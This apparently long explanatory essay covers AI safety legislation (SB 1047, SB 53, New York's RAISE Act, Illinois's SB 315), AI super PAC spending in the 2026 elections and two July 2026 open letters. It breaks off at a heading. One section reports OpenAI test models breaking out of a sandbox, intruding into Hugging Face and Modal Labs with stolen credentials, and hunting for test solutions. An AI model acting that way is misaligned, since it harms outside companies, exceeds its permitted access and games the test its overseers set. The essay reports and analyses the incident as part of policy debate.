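Y Combinator's letter also warned that the bill's "kill switch" and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Developers can't recall published weights, so a duty to shut down every copy would have made it illegal to publish a covered model's weights.

Wiener replied that the shutdown rule covered only models still in the developer's control, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy read the text more closely and found that this condition applied to modified versions of a model but not to the original. The opponents had found a real mistake, which legislators fixed by applying the condition to both in the final bill.

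Open-weight developers had another problem besides the shutdown rule. They would have had to consider what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. If tests showed that a model without safeguards could help someone kill thousands of people, the developer probably could not have released the weights legally.

SB 1047 would not have banned open-weight models. It would not have affected smaller ones, and a developer could have released a very large one if tests showed it was incapable of critical harm. The bill might well have stopped the release of a dangerous model, which was one of its purposes. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely dangerous models are and how much good open release does. Founders who build on free models had more to lose from this part of the bill than from its duties, because they would have had no say in a lab's decision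 to withhold its weights.

### OpenAI and Anthropic write on the same day

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the amended bill. Jason Kwon, a hired executive, signed OpenAI's letter (2024), which opposed the bill. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He said separate state laws would create a "patchwork", slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Meta and Google had also warned legislators that the bill would harm AI development in the state, according to The Markup (2024).

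Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and did not say that any particular test or safeguard was too expensive. His argument for federal rules agrees with Altman's 2023 testimony, but Congress had not created the agency Altman asked for. The bill also would not have applied where federal law overrode it, so Congress could still have acted later.

Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they made a long list of changes. It wanted to keep a "safety core" that required companies to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but let them decide what was in it. The state would mostly act after a catastrophe, and a company whose poor plan had contributed would share the liability. Anthropic argued that a court wouldn't blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop,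 because the maker can't prevent that use, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse.

Legislators accepted many of these changes. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to its liability. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take reasonable care. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and worried about how the state would use its remaining powers to intervene before any harm occurred. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) argued mainly that the bill would stop companies from misleading the public about their safety plans, give them a reason to make those plans effective, and push them to invest in safety research.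 Amodei thought that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and that Congress would not act in time.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) said Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047, while Fortune (2024) said the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose it.

Anthropic had commercial reasons for both letters. It already had a safety policy similar to what the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one. Several of its requests, such as a longer deadline for reporting incidents and narrower protection for whistleblowers, would also have reduced its exposure. But the bill largely spared smaller companies, so supporting it was a poor way to hold back startups. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was also willing to accept legal liability after a catastrophe, which could have cost it a great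 deal.

### Musk and the lab employees

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on 26 August. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI would have had to comply despite his pledge to leave California, according to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024). OpenAI, which he was suing, would have had to comply too. The post is some evidence that he believed his earlier warnings, because he was asking for a rule that would bind his own company, though posting took him little effort.

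On 9 September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting SB 1047, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. At least 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta), according to a count quoted in Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah also signed. The signers were a small fraction of the labs' workforces, but they knew better than most people what the tests would involve.

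Some startups also supported the bill, including the AI developers Imbue and Magic.dev and the note-taking company Notion. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, name them in the statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Within "Little Tech", though, opponents far outnumbered supporters. Academics were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, who had recently founded an AI company, opposed it.

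### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that only the federal government could act. He objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

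Newsom's point about small models is sound, because training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But a law that covered small models would have applied to many of the founders who had asked him to veto the bill. His complaint about basic functions resembles the European founders' argument that governments should regulate uses. It is less convincing here, because the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm, and a model's ability to help build a weapon doesn't depend on whether most customers use it to write emails. Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

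It is hard to know how much the founders influenced Newsom. He did not mention prison or open-weight models in his veto message, and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) reported that some people in Silicon Valley quietly thanked Lowe after the veto.

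### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise California on what to do. In June 2025 they recommended that the state focus on transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, along those lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish basic information about a new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has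 no shutdown rule, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

SB 53's revenue threshold spares young companies paperwork, but revenue is an even poorer guide to danger than training cost. The eight-person startup that reviews leases earns far too little to count as a large developer. A company with nothing to sell yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, could also avoid the heavier duties, even if it spent a billion dollars on training. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full because of that spending.

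Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company still preferred a federal law but argued that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It said the bill would legally require practices that the leading labs already followed, so that they could not cut back under competitive pressure. Anthropic had asked for a similar approach a year earlier.

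| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new Frontier Model Division | Division removed, some powers moved to another agency | No such division |
| Companies decide what is in their safety plans | Partly, with a duty of reasonable care and yearly audits | Yes, within a list of required topics |
| 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
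| No customer checks by cloud providers | Checks kept | No such checks |
| Liability after a catastrophe if a poor plan contributed | Included | Not included |

The last row is awkward for Anthropic, which had described liability as the core of its 2024 proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that under a law that required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 is largely a transparency law. Anthropic may have reasonably decided that a modest law was better than another veto, but the bill it endorsed also placed very little burden on the company.

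OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned again about a patchwork of state rules, with some 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures, and asked California to lead in aligning state rules with national and global ones. It wanted the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards this alignment, and Meta also called it a positive step. Collin McCune of a16z acknowledged that the law took some account of startups' needs but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

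OpenAI also had a bitter dispute with Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a sponsor of both bills. In October 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding his private messages about SB 53, and he accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

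### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had no position on the bill but thought it too broad, and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called the bill "stupid". In 2024, he had made the firm's case against SB 1047 to founders in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024).

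Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed it, but also asked for a federal law. Investors and executives who wanted Congress to override such state laws later spent heavily against the congressional campaign of the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

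The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the state's governor signed in July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law is similar to California's and New York's, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The auditors will have to establish whether a lab follows its published safety framework, which outsiders have so far had to take largely on trust.

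## Founders' money in the 2026 US elections

Congress can override the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026, so founders and investors on both sides of the argument put money into the 2026 congressional elections. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

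### Super PACs and preemption

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals to spend on elections, mostly on advertisements. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Some nonprofits also spend on politics without naming their donors, which critics call "dark money". Both kinds of spending have grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the 2026 elections.

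Much of this money concerned preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws might never take effect. A federal replacement with compulsory audits could be stricter than SB 53, but a ban on state rules with no federal replacement would leave the labs with almost no duties specific to AI safety.

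In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so those who wanted federal law to override state AI laws still needed Congress to act.

### Leading the Future

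Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, and the venture capital firm a16z were the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Fortune, 2025). a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, also donated. Of these donors, only Brockman founded a frontier lab. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

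Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum and using it to help friendly candidates in both parties and punish candidates who want strict rules. If the method works, a legislator who has never met the donors may drop a bill out of fear of them.

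Leading the Future says that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should lead. It wants light rules and a single national standard. Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue that a company selling software nationwide has to comply with all of them, even where their definitions and deadlines conflict. A large lab can hire lawyers to keep track, but a ten-person company may have to avoid some states or give up a product.

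State AI laws do conflict. New York and California, for example, set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. But the heaviest duties in both states apply only to the largest developers, so these differences mostly burden companies like OpenAI. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software, because those can apply to small companies. It is also more convincing from someone who says what the national standard should contain, since an investor who simply wants fewer rules would make the same argument.

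### David Sacks and Jack Clark

Leading the Future planned to align itself with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Sacks argued publicly with Anthropic over an essay by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders.

Clark had written that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom and was relieved, when the light came on, to find they were only clothes or furniture. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find a real creature that even its makers do not fully understand. He was optimistic about how fast the technology would improve, and afraid for the same reason. He worried that AI systems were beginning to help design their successors, and he wanted the public to press labs for more information.

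Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He repeated the company's reasons for supporting SB 53 and pointed out that the law exempts smaller companies from its main duties. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them.

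Amodei made the stronger argument about startups. Sacks could still be partly right about regulatory capture, but SB 53 put little extra burden on Anthropic's main rivals, since OpenAI, Google and Meta already published safety frameworks. Sacks also had a financial interest, having co-founded an investment firm with stakes in AI companies.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.

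On 12 February 2026, Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that AI was advancing faster than policy, that no federal framework was expected soon, and that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups. It expected Public First Action to support transparency about how labs manage risks, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic and Leading the Future both say they want a federal law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether the states should give up their own laws before it exists.

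Anthropic denied that these policies would benefit it as a developer, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also wanted transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This is a fair answer to the charge of harming startups, but a weaker answer to the question of whether Anthropic could gain on OpenAI or Google.

In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and called transparency alone "insufficient". It now asked for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and eventually a government power to slow or block their release. Two years earlier it had asked California's legislators to limit the state mostly to acting after a catastrophe. Anthropic explained that models had become much more capable. Its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year. A power to block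 releases could cost Anthropic far more than either donation, so asking for it is better evidence of conviction than supporting SB 53, although no legislature has yet acted on the request.

The company also stated in July that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. Anthropic's February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had described the first donation as money to back candidates. The restriction probably makes less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

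Public First Action had many donors besides Anthropic. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and a quarter of that had come from Anthropic. It had raised $20 million in the previous ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at the super PACs attacking supporters of regulation.

Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg joined neither camp. Meta set up its own political committees, such as the American Technology Excellence Project. They focus on state elections because state legislators have written most of the AI laws that Meta dislikes.

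### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made one candidate, Alex Bores, its main target. Bores, a state assemblymember and former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers.

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by mid-June Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, an Anthropic investor who had signed the pause letter, pledged another $3.5 million. Sataua gives final totals of more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives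 a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, about 40 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total on the race, more than on any other House primary of the cycle.

Leading the Future's best-known advertisements against Bores were about immigration. They tied him to the software that Palantir, his former employer, sold to the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Lonsdale, who helped pay for the advertisements as a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded Palantir.

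Leading the Future had a practical reason to avoid talking about AI. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and attacking Bores for regulating it would probably have won him votes among Manhattan Democrats. But focusing on ICE instead makes the result harder to interpret, since a vote against Bores over ICE doesn't show what the voter thought of the RAISE Act.

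Bores finished second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. By opposing Bores, Leading the Future therefore helped to elect another supporter of AI regulation.

Bores's defeat may still have been worth $8 million to Leading the Future's donors. He had warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and a legislator in Ohio or Arizona may remember only that Bores sponsored an AI law and lost. But his defeat doesn't show that Leading the Future bought it, because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, and he had other strong opponents.

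### What happened in November

After June, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

Sataua compiled the results of the closest races, which include these:

| Race | Candidate | Supporting network or committees | Amount | Result |
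|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | American Mission (Leading the Future) and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,426 | Lost to Moskowitz |
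| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,428 | Lost, conceding the race |

The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive seat in the November elections. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used that support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina's 1st district, an advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, according to *The AI Election* (2026) by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Both Graham and Buckhout lost. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account.

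The evidence is weak for Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In Florida, the only race in the table where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one and lost. Republicans also did badly nationwide. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Without any AI money, Graham and Flint might well have lost and Moskowitz might have won.

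A network's overall win rate would be even less informative. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains that a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent in safe seats may still buy goodwill with members of Congress who will vote on preemption, but nobody can measure that until they vote.

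Voters also objected to AI data centres, a more immediate concern than the risks founders warn about, and on the same day rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many of the advertisements that Tech Oversight collected linked data centres and technology companies to the cost of living. A voter who is angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on whether labs should publish safety frameworks, so the election is poor evidence of whether the public supports or opposes laws like SB 53.

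### Greg Brockman's second donation

Brockman's conduct during the campaign did not match his promises. In 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. He told WIRED, in an interview that Gizmodo summarised, that AI would be the most impactful thing humanity had ever created and that the most important thing was "getting that right" and making it benefit everyone. He saw himself as apolitical and wanted the government to support AI while it was getting bad press.

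Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total. In February 2026 it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that OpenAI employees saw the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. In May he said that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. OpenAI then published a statement that "no outside political group" spoke for it.

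Ten days later, in June, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. He had no plans to give more. This became public only when the Times reported it on 30 September. In July, some OpenAI employees had promised a total of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which later claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind.

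His explanation to his staff was about OpenAI's reputation and morale. It doesn't show that he had come to support state safety laws or regretted the campaign against Bores. Altman's criticism that October was also practical. He said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Brockman and five other technology executives also signed an AI safety agreement with the Trump administration, promising to accept independent audits, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese report that contrasts the promise with his donation. He could honestly hold both positions if he thinks audits are useful but only the federal government should require them. But if Congress passed the single national standard that Leading the Future wants and did not include an audit requirement, Illinois could no longer enforce the audits in its new law.

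## Two letters of July 2026: open weights and the pace of AI development

As the super PACs prepared for the November elections, two open letters divided the AI industry along different lines. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Four days later, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. OpenAI backed both letters, but Anthropic backed only the employees'.

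### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

The companies were reacting to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration had already restricted closed models that summer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

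The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, and Amazon joined after the launch. Willison counted 235 companies on 2 August, and the total had passed 270 a day later, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

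Companies rather than individuals signed the letter, so the list is only indirect evidence of what their founders think. Arthur Mensch's Mistral and Robin Rombach's Black Forest Labs signed at the launch, as one would expect of companies that release open-weight models. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed later. So did Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, which is much easier with access to the weights. Notion also signed, although it had supported SB 1047 in 2024, when opponents were calling that bill a threat to open models.

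### Competition, safety and distillation

The signers argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. A startup that reviews property leases, for example, could run a small open model on routine clauses and pay a frontier lab only for the difficult ones. It could also keep its data on its own computers and change suppliers without starting again. The signers expected open weights to create competition in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as models.

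This is a good argument for founders who rent their models from a lab, because an open alternative limits what the lab can charge them. It also suits Nvidia and Microsoft, which led the letter. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can earn money from a customer who runs a free model. Cheaper models may even leave that customer with more to spend on computing. But training a free model is still expensive, so the competition lasts only as long as some company has a reason to keep paying for the training.

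The signers admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still thought openness might be one of the most important paths to safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, they wrote, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. Outsiders can examine an open model, whereas a closed one can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure for everyone who depends on them.

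They compared open-weight models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works well for a hospital that wants to find flaws in the model it uses, but less well for misuse. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, users install the new version to stay safe, but a criminal with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

The signers also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. The developer might put a million questions to a large model, collect the answers and train a smaller model to give similar ones. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with much less computing power. Willison found this defense surprising. American officials had been attacking Chinese labs for distilling American models, and the US trade representative called it a form of intellectual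 property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The signers separated distillation in general from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they wanted governments to handle with targeted rules. They did not explain how to tell the two apart. A company that distils its own large model into a cheaper one is plainly doing nothing wrong. The hard case is a lab that breaches a competitor's terms of service by collecting its model's answers, and two signers could disagree about whether that is unlawful.

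### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's absence drew as much comment as the letter itself. David Sacks accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model startup 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures, The Next Web reported.

Dario Amodei answered for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so it would make no difference whether American companies could download Chinese models.

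Amodei also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could make this worse, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop terrorists. He admitted that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

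Amodei proposed stricter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He reasoned that China makes few advanced chips of its own and that more computing power generally produces a better model, so China could not overtake the United States without American chips. Distillation weakens this barrier because it takes less computing power than training a model from scratch.

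Amodei agreed with the open-weights signers about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disputed their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. Testing is a more convincing approach than a ban or a general assurance that openness is safe, because the balance between attack and defence probably differs from one field to another.

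However, all three of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic commercially. Controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but an open-weight developer would find them harder to pass because it can't correct a mistake after release. His rejection of a ban is some evidence against a commercial motive, since a ban would have removed cheap competitors from the American market. But much of the industry was already fighting the ban, so he may have given up little by opposing it.

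### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, three days before the open-weights letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had broken into another company's computers during a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, which Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026) described as standard practice in such tests.

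The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that stores software packages and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They entered its systems using stolen credentials and further flaws. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test, and had already reported it to law enforcement, Nolan wrote. OpenAI's agents also broke into Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI concluded that the models had been extremely focused on solving ExploitGym, The Decoder reported.

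Both sides of the argument over open weights could cite the incident. Neither model's weights were public, so the incident supported the claim that closed models can also be dangerous, and Hugging Face and Modal both signed the open-weights letter. But OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model and restrict access to it afterwards, which would have been impossible if other people had already downloaded the weights.

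Sam Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, the day the employees published their letter, he said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

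### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

The employees wrote that leading AI companies might be close to automating AI research. AI systems already did a growing share of the work of building better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and had asked for a way to coordinate a global pause. The employees feared that capabilities might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control the results.

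*Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government back international work on technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. The employees wanted governments to have the means to do this, but did not ask them to use it yet, and some signers thought AI was currently developing at the right speed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

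The employees did not specify the tools. Any agreement to slow down would need a definition of what the labs must limit, a way to detect cheating and an authority to decide when the limits begin and end. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggesting that if a lab reports enough detail about a calculation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. An inspector might use this to check whether a data centre was doing the work its owner described.

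Critics replied within hours. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signers' employers "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The employees had tried to answer this objection in the letter by describing the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country, the kind of situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

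Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets 1. Whatever its competitor does, a lab gets one more point by racing, so both race, although both would prefer to slow down together. If each lab could check what the other was doing, it could promise to slow down for as long as the other did.

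The example shows why a founder might sincerely want a slowdown while continuing to race. But a lab can stop alone for a short time, at least when it has a serious problem to fix, as OpenAI had just done by pausing its own training after the break-in. A long slowdown would be much harder to sustain alone, and would do less good if competitors carried on.

China poses a similar problem on a larger scale. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The employees answered by asking for an international effort, but the Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would hold back the United States. Labs also need the government's help at home, because an agreement among competitors to produce less, or more slowly, can violate antitrust law, an obstacle several signers mentioned.

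### The founders who signed

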